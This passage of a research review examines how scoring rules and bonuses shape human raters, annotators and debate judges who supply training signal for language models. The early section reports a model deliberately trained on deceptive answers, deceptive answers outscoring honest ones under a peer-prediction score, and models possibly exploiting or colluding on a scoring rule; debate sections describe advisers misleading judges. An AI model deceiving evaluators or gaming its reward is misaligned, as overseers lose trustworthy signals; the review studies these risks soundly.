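The idea is that an honest, informative answer makes other answers easier to predict. If all the models always gave the same stock answer, an expert that expected this would not predict the others any better after reading one, so the score would be zero. The researchers prove that honesty is an equilibrium of their mechanism and that, unlike in the candy game, no other equilibrium gives a higher score. But the proof assumes that the models and the expert share the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second result relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups of models.

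To test the method in training, the researchers first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy without access to the correct answers, even though the expert that supplied the probabilities had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

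The scores were less reliable in some other tests. Their correlation with accuracy was strong in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), near zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Larger experts sometimes produced less reliable scores than smaller ones. The correlation between scores and the correctness of individual answers was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. In another test, with four participating models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half of the models were deceptive, while scores from a much smaller expert were more resistant to deception.

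The training result shows that a score can change a model's behavior even when no one tells the model how the score works. The model didn't need any belief about the score, because the training procedure compared the scores and adjusted the model to make the better-scoring answer more likely. A paid rater, by contrast, has to connect the payment with their answers and then decide to act on it. Lehmann's claim that a mechanism has no effect if its designer can't convey it was about human respondents and doesn't carry over to this kind of training.

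The closest human case is the small experiment in which Weaver and Prelec showed people their truth-serum earnings without explaining them. Those participants had only 60 items to learn from and could respond only to differences they noticed. The model learned from thousands of times as many comparisons. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, so even a difference as small as a one-cent loss, which a rater would overlook, could determine which answer the model learned to prefer.

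Mistakes in a scoring rule are more dangerous when it is used to train models than when it is used to pay people. A person who doesn't understand a flawed rule may ignore it and answer honestly, as most people on flat pay did in the candy game. But if deceptive answers score higher, training will make the model more deceptive. The training experiment used pairs of answers collected in advance, so it couldn't show whether models that keep generating new answers as they train would find a shared way to raise their scores.

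The contrast with people is weaker when a model has information about how it will be scored. The researchers note that their incentives could also influence a model without further training if it reasons about how to maximize its score while answering. Such a model would act on its interpretation of the scoring rule, and could misread or exploit the rule much as a human rater might.

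## Bonuses for people who label data for language models

The mechanisms in the laboratory experiments are mostly designed to make people honest. Companies that buy preference labels have a more basic worry that annotators may not have read the two answers at all, so their checks and bonuses mainly target effort. These work only if annotators see a connection between effort and pay.

### How companies check annotators

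In managed production systems, preference labels come from paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI chose labelers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as a mix of an honor code and cumbersome expert checks.

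Workers may believe that even a flat fee depends on their performance. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, paid 1,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk 50 cents to find 20 spelling errors in an article. Requesters on that platform can reject poor work, and the worker then loses the fee and some reputation. A $1 bonus for finding 75 percent of the errors that other workers found led to 1.3 more corrections on average, but so did an extra dollar with no conditions. Workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when the researchers promised them that a single correction would guarantee their fee.

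These workers had apparently been trying to meet an unstated standard. That is further evidence against Lehmann's claim that a scheme has no effect if its designer can't convey it, although the workers seem to have come up with the rule themselves. The promise made no significant difference to people who could earn the performance bonus, perhaps because they already had a clear target.

### Paying for effort the company can't see

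Economists call this a *principal-agent problem*, in which the company (the principal) wants effort from the annotator (the agent) but sees only a noisy sign of it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who labels a fraction η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. The company estimates η from a sample of the labels.

Comparing annotators' labels with an expert's is a poor way to detect carelessness when the answers are close in quality. If careful annotators and experts each prefer answer A with probability 0.9, an annotator who is always careful will agree with the expert 82 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of items and guesses on the rest will agree 75.6 percent of the time. If A is only slightly better, so that both prefer it with probability 0.6, the two rates are 52 and 51.6 percent. For three of the four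 preference datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. To assess an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, a company would then need experts to label 10 to 50 percent of the same items every week, which could remove much of the reason for using annotators.

One proposal is to show annotators some of the same items twice. If careful annotators change their answer 5 percent of the time, an annotator who is always careful will be consistent on 95 percent of the repeated items, and one who is careful on 80 percent of them will be consistent on 86 percent. This difference doesn't depend on whether annotators agree with one another. But the method assumes that careless annotators answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and so would one who misunderstood the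 bonus in the same way each time.

The company then has to turn its estimate into pay. The simplest contract is a base payment plus a fixed bonus for passing a test, such as giving consistent answers on 90 of 100 repeated items. More checks would make the result more predictable if an annotator's effort stayed the same. But a strategic annotator responds to them by reducing their effort until they are only a little above the cutoff, so some uncertainty about the bonus remains.

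Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much the company loses because it cannot observe effort directly. With n checked items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus, and in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Checking 400 items instead of 100 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the fixed bonus and 4 under the steadily rising pay.

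Both results assume that the annotator knows the contract and correctly calculates how effort changes the chance of being paid. An annotator who thinks the cutoff is 60 percent when it is 90 percent may put in too little effort and miss the bonus, and the company may conclude that the bonus was too small.

### Ninety workers and two golden questions

Golden questions partly avoid the problem of close calls, because the company can choose items with clear answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that these questions should also look like the ordinary ones, so that annotators treat them the same way. They suggest using an existing reward model to find pairs in which one answer is almost certainly better. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90 percent of the pairs where its confidence was highest.

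They then recruited 90 workers on the platform Prolific. Each worker saw nine pairs of answers to questions about topics like smuggling weapons or cyberbullying a classmate, and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine were golden questions. For half the workers, these looked like the other seven, while for the other half they included an instruction to select a particular response to get the bonus.

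The task description promised a base payment and a bonus worth half as much. It said that workers would earn the bonus only by getting one attention-check question right, and that this question would resemble the rest. In fact, workers had to answer both golden questions correctly to get the bonus. The table shows their average accuracy on the seven ordinary questions, which also had fairly clear answers.

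| Golden questions | Workers who passed both | Workers who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly labeled | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |

A worker who took the description literally would expect one question to decide the bonus and the other eight to earn nothing extra. With disguised checks, the worker couldn't tell which question counted, so it made sense to answer them all carefully. With labeled checks, the worker would discover that the check didn't look like the other questions after all. After answering it, they might reasonably think the bonus was settled and rush through the rest. The description also left workers to guess who decides which answer is correct.

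The researchers didn't ask workers what they thought the rule was, so the results can't show whether anyone reasoned this way. People who passed the checks also did better on the other questions, but this doesn't show that the bonus increased effort, since every worker could earn it. With disguised checks, the link may reflect skill as much as attention, because the golden questions tested the same ability as the ordinary ones.

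The labeled checks mainly tested whether people read to the end of the prompt and followed the instruction there. In one check, workers had to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about a former partner, although the task was to choose the safer answer. A worker who compared the two responses carefully but skimmed the prompt would have failed. This may be one reason why workers who failed the labeled checks were still fairly accurate.

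Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that disguised questions are better at distinguishing good annotators and may encourage more careful work. The first conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each worker answered only seven questions, so the two differences in the table amount to about half a question and four-fifths of a question. These differences are 4.1 percentage points apart, but the standard error of that gap would be about 5 points even if half of each group had passed. Supporting the second conclusion would require a group of workers who had no chance of a bonus.

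### What participants hear about their bonus

Researchers seldom report how they explain a bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Of these, 88 described the pay and 52 offered a bonus, usually for performance. The researchers mostly chose the amounts by rule of thumb. Only five of the 97 studies discussed how the scheme was explained to participants. In one, a comprehension test included a question about the reward. In another, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2, but paid everyone the bonus.

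Kaur and colleagues point out that some researchers may have explained their bonuses carefully to participants without reporting it. Either way, a reader usually can't tell which incentive the participants thought they had. The studies also concern people who use AI advice rather than people who produce training data, but they recruit from the same kinds of platforms that data labelers work on.

Even a complete description of a bonus scheme can leave the best strategy unclear. *Double or Nothing* (2014) reproduces instructions for a bonus that depends on the worker's answers to golden questions and the confidence stated in each answer. A correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raises the bonus by 50 percent, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. A correct answer marked "moderately sure" raises it by 40 percent, and a wrong one halves it. "I don't know" leaves it unchanged.

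To maximize their average bonus, workers should mark "absolutely sure" only if they are more than 83 percent confident, and "I don't know" if they are less than 56 percent confident. The instructions list the consequences but not these cutoffs. For a worker who is 90 percent confident, marking "absolutely sure" multiplies the bonus by 1.35 on average, and marking "moderately sure" multiplies it by 1.31. The instructions print the word "ZERO" in capitals, but if this alarms the worker into choosing "moderately sure", they lose only 3 percent of the expected bonus.

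### Probability bonuses for judging cell images

The medical labeling platform DiagnosUs has used a scoring rule much like those in the laboratory. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) had 290 of its users look for blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer. About half reported probabilities. A third of the images were golden questions, and after each one these users saw the right answer and a score from the binarized quadratic rule.

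The money, however, went to the 12 people with the highest average scores in each contest, in prizes from $30 down to $1. Like other prizes for top scorers, these can make exaggeration worthwhile even though the scoring rule is proper.

The golden questions also affected people's judgment. Among the images without feedback, 20 percent showed blasts. When the golden images had the same proportion, individual users missed 35 to 40 percent of the blasts. When half of the golden images showed blasts, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. Users probably learned from the feedback how often to expect a blast. A company that fills its golden questions with unusually clear or common cases may also change how annotators judge the other items.

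*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, November 2026) used similar images but explained its bonus only in general terms. The 300 novices each received $3, plus a chance to win $4. The chance was 1 minus the average squared error of their probabilities in a final test of 180 images. They were told that confident judgments would help if they were right but "dramatically worsen" their chances if they were wrong. They could see the formula only after finishing.

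Before the test, participants judged 100 images and got the correct answers as feedback. They judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each one. Twice in each phase, they learned what chance of the bonus they would have earned. A third of the participants saw the AI's predictions as cautious probabilities, a third as more confident probabilities, and a third as yes-or-no classifications.

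At the start, participants were far too certain. Almost half of their reports were at or below 10 percent or at or above 90 percent, although they were on the right side of 50 percent only about 70 percent of the time. Only the group that saw the AI's cautious probabilities became better calibrated (its reported probabilities came closer to the actual frequencies), and its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. All three groups had the same bonus and the same explanation, so the improvement came from the AI's example. Participants in this group seem to have copied the AI's general level of caution, because they did not get much better at telling which cells were difficult.

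The warning about confident mistakes evidently didn't make these people cautious enough. Danz and colleagues found the opposite, a bias toward the center, when they displayed the payoffs. Withholding the numbers might prevent hedging, but the tasks also differed. The students in Pittsburgh already knew the correct probability, whereas these novices had to judge how reliable their own perception was. Because the study had no group that saw the formula first, we can't tell whether the difference came from how the bonus was explained or from the difficulty of the task.

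The incentive was also weaker than the warning suggested. A participant who is right 70 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent confidence has a 73 percent chance of getting the bonus. Reporting 70 percent instead would raise that chance to 79 percent, an increase worth 25 cents on average in a session that took nearly an hour. A single confident mistake among 180 images costs the participant about 2 cents on average.

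### What a reward model learns from a cautious rater

Suppose a rater believes with probability 0.9 that answer A is better than answer B but reports 0.7. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the reward model commonly used for such data, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the rewards. The reward gap r_A − r_B is therefore ln[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of the reported probability p. The report of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.85, whereas an honest report of 0.9 would give 2.20.

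If every rater reduces every log-odds by the same proportion, the rankings stay the same and only the scale changes. In the idealized training described earlier, which multiplies an answer's probability by e^(βr), the developer could correct for this by making β 2.6 times as large. A developer who didn't notice would get a model that shifts too little toward the better answers. At β = 1, the odds of A over B would rise by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.

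Real raters' caution is unlikely to shrink the log-odds by the same factor every time. A rater who moves every report halfway to 0.5, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.55. The first change leaves 39 percent of the log-odds and the second leaves 49 percent, so no single value of β can correct both.

Rankings can change when only some raters understand the rule. Suppose raters believe that answer A beats answer C with probability 0.9 and that answer B beats C with probability 0.8. If the people who compare A with C misread the rule and report 0.7, while those who compare B with C report honestly, A's reward is 0.85 above C's and B's is 1.39 above C's, so the reward model ranks B above A. With one rater per comparison, this could happen by chance, but such errors should largely cancel out over many prompts. They won't cancel out if a company sends certain kinds of answers to a group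 of annotators who were given worse instructions.

The ranking can also change when everyone compares the same two answers but the groups disagree. Suppose 60 percent of raters believe with probability 0.9 that A is better, and 40 percent believe it with probability 0.1. If all report honestly, the average is 0.58 and A wins. If the first group misunderstands the rule and reports 0.7, the average falls to 0.46 and B wins, because the first group has in effect halved the weight of its own opinion by reporting a number half as far from 0.5. If both groups held the same opinions, the first group's caution would shrink the gap between A and B without reversing it.

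*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in two datasets used for RLHF, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Those annotators may have been inconsistent because they had no settled opinions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of misunderstanding how they were paid.

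This kind of caution has no effect if annotators only mark the better answer, since a rater who would report 0.7 still marks A. Carelessness does, and it can affect the reward model in the same way as cautious reports. Suppose annotators choose A 90 percent of the time when they are careful, but flip a coin for half of their labels. A then wins 70 percent of the comparisons, and the gap is again 0.85. Golden questions can expose the coin flippers, who will get about a quarter of the obvious ones wrong. They won't expose a cautious rater who always favors the right answer unless the company also examines the reported probabilities.

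A company that does so can correct some of the distortion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes reward models with a separate parameter for how closely each annotator's choices follow the rewards. Epping and colleagues used the golden images to estimate how reported log-odds related to the truth and adjusted the other reports accordingly. When 20 percent of the golden images showed blasts, majority votes from groups of nine users missed 28 percent of blasts. Averaged probabilities, adjusted first for each user and then for the group, missed about 9 percent. With only the adjustment for each user, individual misses rose to about 60 percent.

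### No direct test on annotators

No published experiment appears to have varied how well annotators understand a scoring rule while they rate a language model's answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues changed the golden questions but not the description of the bonus. The two studies of cell images used scoring rules, but neither compared different explanations of them. The claim that misunderstood bonuses distort the labels used to train language models is therefore an inference from laboratory experiments.

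The inference is most plausible where a company asks for probabilities and pays by a formula, because that work closely resembles the laboratory tasks. It is weaker for ordinary preference labels, where a bonus for passing golden questions gives annotators no reason to hedge. Misunderstanding that bonus is more likely to change how hard they work, as in the proofreading experiment, or whose opinion they try to match.

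Experience could push the results in either direction. An annotator who does the same job for months has more chances than a student in a one-hour experiment to learn what earns a bonus and to exploit it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most proposed payment mechanisms for truthful preferences ignore repeated dealings, which give workers more room to misreport strategically. A company that already uses golden questions could study both effects by randomly assigning annotators different correct descriptions of the same bonus and following their answers over several months.

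## Scoring the human judges of AI debates

Judges of AI debates often state a probability, so they can hedge in a way that annotators who only mark the better answer cannot. One experiment used a proper scoring rule to grade these probabilities.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them argue for opposite answers before a judge. They assumed that a lie is easier to expose than to defend. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

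In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both protocols with human debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations. In each round the judge wrote comments, stated a probability for each of two answers, and decided whether to continue. Nineteen people took part, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

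### One number with two uses

The judge's verdict is the final probability they give each answer. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of p after choosing to continue t times, the judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t. Each debater's score is log₂ of the final probability the judge gives that debater's answer, with no penalty for length.

The table shows the scores before the length penalty. The fourth column is for a judge who believes the favored answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct, and the last column shows the favored debater's score minus the other debater's.

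| Probability reported for the favored answer | Judge's score if it is correct | Judge's score if it is wrong | Expected score at a belief of 0.8 | Gap between the debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.76 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −2.32 | −0.72 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.15 | −3.32 | −0.79 | 3.17 |
| 0.95 | −0.07 | −4.32 | −0.92 | 4.25 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −6.64 | −1.34 | 6.63 |

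The logarithmic rule penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. A judge who believes the probability is 0.8 has an expected score of −0.72 for reporting 0.8, −0.80 for reporting 0.65, and −0.92 for reporting 0.95.

A judge's caution affects the debaters' rewards more than the judge's own. A judge who believes 0.9 and reports 0.7 loses 0.17 points on average, but the gap between the debaters' rewards falls from 3.17 to 1.22. Researchers call the honest debater's score minus the dishonest debater's the *agent score difference*, and use it to measure how much more honesty is rewarded. Hedging shrinks this difference, while exaggerating makes it larger when the verdict is right and more negative when the verdict is wrong. If training rewarded only the debater whose answer the judge favored, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 would have the same effect.

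A misreport can also misdirect the debate, because the debaters see the judge's probability after every round. If a judge hedges by reporting 0.7, the honest debater may spend the next turn on a point the judge has already accepted. Michael and colleagues suggest training an AI judge on human verdicts, possibly on the stated probabilities. In that case, the AI judge could learn the human judges' habits of hedging or exaggerating.

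### What the judges saw and what they stood to gain

While judges chose a probability, a bar graph showed the final score they would get if each answer was correct. The researchers ranked the judges on a leaderboard by average score and asked them to maximize it. But they paid the judges by the hour regardless of score, so the only thing a judge could lose by ignoring the score was standing among colleagues.

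The graph resembled the display that drew students' reports toward 50 percent in the Pittsburgh experiment. It showed that a report of 0.95 would score −0.07 if right and −4.32 if wrong, while a report of 0.7 would score −0.51 or −1.74. A judge who only compared these bars could easily prefer 0.7. If the Pittsburgh result carries over, the judges' reports were probably too close to 50 percent.

### Too cautious and too sure

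Judges chose the correct answer in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies. Hedging can't explain this difference, because a judge who gives an answer a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9 still favors it. However, the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, when the mix of participants had changed, and the difference is only just statistically significant after adjusting for who judged (p = 0.049).

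If judges misunderstand how they are scored, the effect is more likely to appear in the probabilities they report. In human debates, judges who were less than 90 percent confident tended to be right more often than they predicted, but those who were at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time. In human consultancies, judges were overconfident both below and above 90 percent.

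The bar graph might explain the caution below 90 percent, but it can't have affected all judges the same way, because judges of consultancies saw the same graph and were overconfident. If judges misread the rule as rewarding boldness, that would explain the overconfidence at the top of the scale but not the caution further down.

Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. They averaged −0.89, whereas a judge who was right in 84 percent of debates and reported 84 percent confidence every time would have averaged about −0.77, assuming the usual number of rounds. The gap arose largely because a wrong verdict at 99 percent confidence loses 6.64 points. Either the judges did not appreciate the size of this penalty, although the graph showed it each time, or they were sincerely almost certain of their verdicts.

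Flawed questions may explain some of the judges' excess confidence. Debaters, who had read the stories, sometimes doubted the official answer. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings that even a perfect judge would have matched the official answer only about 92.5 percent of the time. A judge who understood the story correctly could thus be 99 percent confident and still be marked wrong. On this estimate, flawed questions could account for more than half of judges' errors at 95 percent confidence or higher, if those debates had the usual share of flawed questions.

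The leaderboard may also have encouraged judges to overstate their confidence, as prizes for top scorers can. Suppose a judge who is right 90 percent of the time reports 0.99 in ten debates. The judge has a 35 percent chance of making no mistakes and so outranking everyone who reported 0.9. Judges need to understand the score well to gamble this way.

The six researchers who took part presumably understood the scoring rule, since they prove in their article that it is proper. If they were as overconfident as the students, misunderstanding the rule would be an unlikely cause of the overconfidence. But the published calibration results pool all participants, so the two groups can't be compared from them.

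### Why judges stopped when they did

A third of the mistakes in human debates, about eight of only about 24, followed an early stop. In 25 percent of the mistakes, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 percent, the judge ended it immediately after changing sides. We can't tell whether stopping early caused these mistakes without knowing how often judges who stopped just as early were right.

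A judge who overestimated the length penalty would stop too soon, but one who understood it perfectly might too. Michael and colleagues set the penalty at 0.05 per round because a judge who is 90 percent confident gains more than that if another round raises their confidence to 92 percent. That gain is indeed 0.067, but the next round may instead make the judge less confident. If it is equally likely to leave the judge at 95 or 85 percent, it adds only 0.02 to the expected score, so stopping is better. Another round is worth the penalty only if it could move the judge by about eight points in either direction.

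Fear of the penalty doesn't explain how judges behaved in the other sessions, though. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then a leading model, in place of the human experts. These sessions and the human consultancies lasted about four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for human debates. Each round improved the judge's logarithmic score by no more than about 0.01, far less than the 0.05 penalty for that round. Average scores ranged from −1.16 to −1.24, while a judge who reported 50 percent at the start would have scored −1.

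Both patterns could arise because judges stop when they feel sure and continue when they don't, without giving the penalty much thought. Skilled human debaters can make judges feel sure within a round or two, but GPT-4, which kept repeating quotations it had already used, often could not. One piece of advice from the researchers' feedback sessions was that people judging AI debaters should consider the scoring rule and end an uninformative debate with low confidence, which some judges had presumably not been doing.

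Michael and colleagues offer a different reason, that the score did not account for the time and effort of judging another round. They suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of sides, or raising the reward for being correct. The extra round would help whatever the cause, unlike a clearer explanation of the score, which would help only if judges had misread it.

### Confidence without a score

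Later studies mostly dropped the elaborate scoring. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds, which removed the decision about when to stop. Human judges were 88 percent accurate with debate and 78 percent with consultancy, and their confidence was better calibrated with debate.

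The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21. They selected judges by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, and deliberately did not use the correct answers. This probably removed careless judges, but it would not remove judges who shared a misunderstanding, since they would agree with one another.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people with mainstream or skeptical views about Covid-19 judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of debate, because the researchers chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already judged consultancies, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully.

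Before and after each session, judges rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better). The judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancy was less accurate than that. They were most overconfident when they put their confidence above 80 percent.

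Another problem is that some judges reported a confidence of 40 percent or less in the answer they had just chosen. With only two answers available, that makes no sense as a probability, because the other answer would then be more likely. In the debate condition, the published rates of changed answers imply that about 57 percent of these judges' first answers were correct. The judges probably used low numbers to mean "I'm guessing". If so, a calibration plot that treats those numbers as probabilities shows an error they did not make.

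*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the same ambiguity. Its scale ran from "not at all confident" at 0 to "extremely confident" at 100. A person choosing between two statements by tossing a coin could reasonably enter 0, although the chance of being right is 50 percent. A clearly explained scoring rule would at least give the number a defined meaning, so that each judge would not have to invent one.

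Carro and colleagues tested 507 people in five designs, using arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about topics such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The changes differed by 18.8 points, but the final figures differed by only 8.8 because the debate group started 10 points lower.

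Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy, while accuracy did not improve. The researchers paid roughly by the hour, with occasional bonuses, and describe no reward for well-calibrated confidence. A misread scoring rule therefore can't be the cause, and a persuasive adviser seems to be enough to make people overconfident. The judges in the 2023 consultancies, who were also overconfident, may not have misunderstood their scoring rule.

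After a debate, judges' confidence was still some guide to whether they were right. Of the people who had read one, including those who would later discuss it with others, 61 percent were right, compared with 75 percent of those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. The highly confident judges were probably too sure, but a developer could still give their verdicts more weight.

### Judges who answer a different question

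Judges who understand how they are scored can still misunderstand the task. In the 2023 experiment, judges had to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. This is usually the true answer, but not when the question is flawed. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts by hand and found that the judge had misread the question in 17 percent of them and that the question was faulty in 13 percent.

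However, their list of possible causes does not include misunderstanding the score. The form that judges filled in after each debate had questions about their reasoning and strategies, but none about what they thought the score rewarded. They would have listed a judge who misread the rule under another cause, perhaps stopping too early.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough check of the task in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their study, 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Judges received $4.50, plus $0.50 if they chose the side accusing the culprit.

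The instructions explained the bonus. Judges then had two attempts at a question about the goal of the study, and those who failed both could not continue. The right answer was to choose the side accusing the actual culprit rather than, for example, the side that argued better. The question tested whether judges understood the task, not the bonus, but the two are almost the same here because a fixed prize for a correct choice gives judges a reason to pick the side more likely to be right.

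Even so, a few judges seem to have done something else. The researchers classified 242 written explanations by the task the judge appeared to be performing. In 155, the judge simply tried to work out who was guilty. In 46, the judge looked for clues that were not in the story. Another 28 mixed deciding the case with rating the arguments, and 13 only rated the arguments. Judges' accuracy was not clearly related to the task they seemed to have in mind. The classification is rough, since explanations were optional and the two coders initially agreed on only 70 percent of them.

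After each session, Carro and colleagues asked judges about an uncontroversial detail of the topic. This question can identify judges who did not read the arguments, but a judge could answer it correctly and still think the aim was to reward the better debater. The written justifications in the Covid-19 study could reveal this misunderstanding if someone coded them for it.

### Judges persuaded by a bad argument

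The remaining possibility is that judges know what they are supposed to do, want to do it, and still fall for a weak argument. Researchers can detect this in most of these studies because they know which side is right. In the 2023 consultancies, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. In the Covid-19 study, only 49 percent of judges who began with the correct answer still gave it after the consultant argued against it.

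Carro and colleagues report that after a debate, 21 percent of judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 percent switched from the right answer to a wrong one. After consultancy, the figures were 20 and 23 percent, so the adviser moved judges to wrong answers about as often as to right ones.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested persuasion more directly by rewriting one side's arguments to add professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, extra length, or repeated appeals to an opening point. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Across all four techniques, the rewriting shifted verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

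This is good evidence that judges respond to presentation, but the size of the shift is hard to generalize. The researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had already moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The longer arguments also contained an additional relevant reason and its supporting facts, and a judge who gives weight to those isn't necessarily making a mistake. The estimated shifts for the other three techniques were between 7 and 9 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

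Speaking order mattered more than any of the rewriting. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent of the time when it spoke second. Overall, they were right about 52 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The 107 judges who gave the highest confidence ratings, 6 or 7 out of 7, were right less than half the time, although their pay did not depend on those ratings.

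Weak motivation may have contributed to these results. The researchers had planned a $1 bonus but halved it to 50 cents to save money. If careful reading raised a judge's chance of being right from 50 to 75 percent, the judge would earn 12.5 cents more on average. Every judge was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have made judges harder to sway.

Judges who later identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Recognizing the technique may have protected them, but they were asked which side was manipulated only after giving their verdict, and people who have just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased. They were also no better than the other judges at finding the culprit.

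### What nobody has varied

None of these five studies gave judges different explanations of the same score and compared their verdicts. As far as is known, only the 2023 experiment graded judges' probabilities with a proper scoring rule, and it showed every judge the same graph. The other studies show that judges can be overconfident or easily swayed even when there is little or no score to misread. The 2023 results could therefore have arisen even if judges understood the score, though misunderstanding remains a possible cause.

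The Pittsburgh finding is still a reason for concern, but two differences make the comparison uncertain. The 2023 judges learned the correct answer after every debate, so they had far more chances to see how exaggeration hurt their scores. They also had to form their own beliefs from conflicting arguments.

Testing judges on known probabilities could help show whether their errors come from misunderstanding the scoring rule or from being misled by arguments. Between debates, judges could use the same screen and scoring rule to report the probability of drawing a red card from a deck in which eight of ten cards are red. A judge who reports 0.7 instead of 0.8 can't have been misled by an argument, because there was none. The experimenter could also offer to reveal more information about the card in exchange for deducting 0.05 points, and calculate exactly when a judge should accept. If judges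 handled the cards well and still reported 99 percent for wrong answers in debates, a better explanation of the score would be unlikely to help them.

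## Which explanations and comprehension checks work

Economists have compared explanations of a rule most directly in experiments on matching markets, which assign students to schools or new doctors to hospitals. Participants rank the places they might get, and under some rules an honest ranking is their best choice. The experiments show that people can learn to carry out such a rule without realizing that they do best by ranking honestly.

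### Why an honest ranking is best

The best-known rule is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant first applies to the hospital at the top of their list. A hospital with ten places holds the ten applicants it ranks highest and rejects the others. Each rejected applicant then applies to the next hospital on their list, which compares them with the applicants it already holds and may reject one of those to make room. Places become final only when every applicant has one or has reached the end of their list.

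Suppose an applicant prefers City Hospital to Lakeside but expects City to say no. Ranking City first doesn't hurt their chances at Lakeside, because if City rejects them, they apply to Lakeside next, and Lakeside considers them on the same terms as people who applied earlier. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) contrasts this with the Boston mechanism, an older rule for school choice, under which other schools may fill their seats while a student's first choice is considering them. Someone who ranks Lakeside first because it looks safer may be applying a lesson that was correct under the Boston mechanism.

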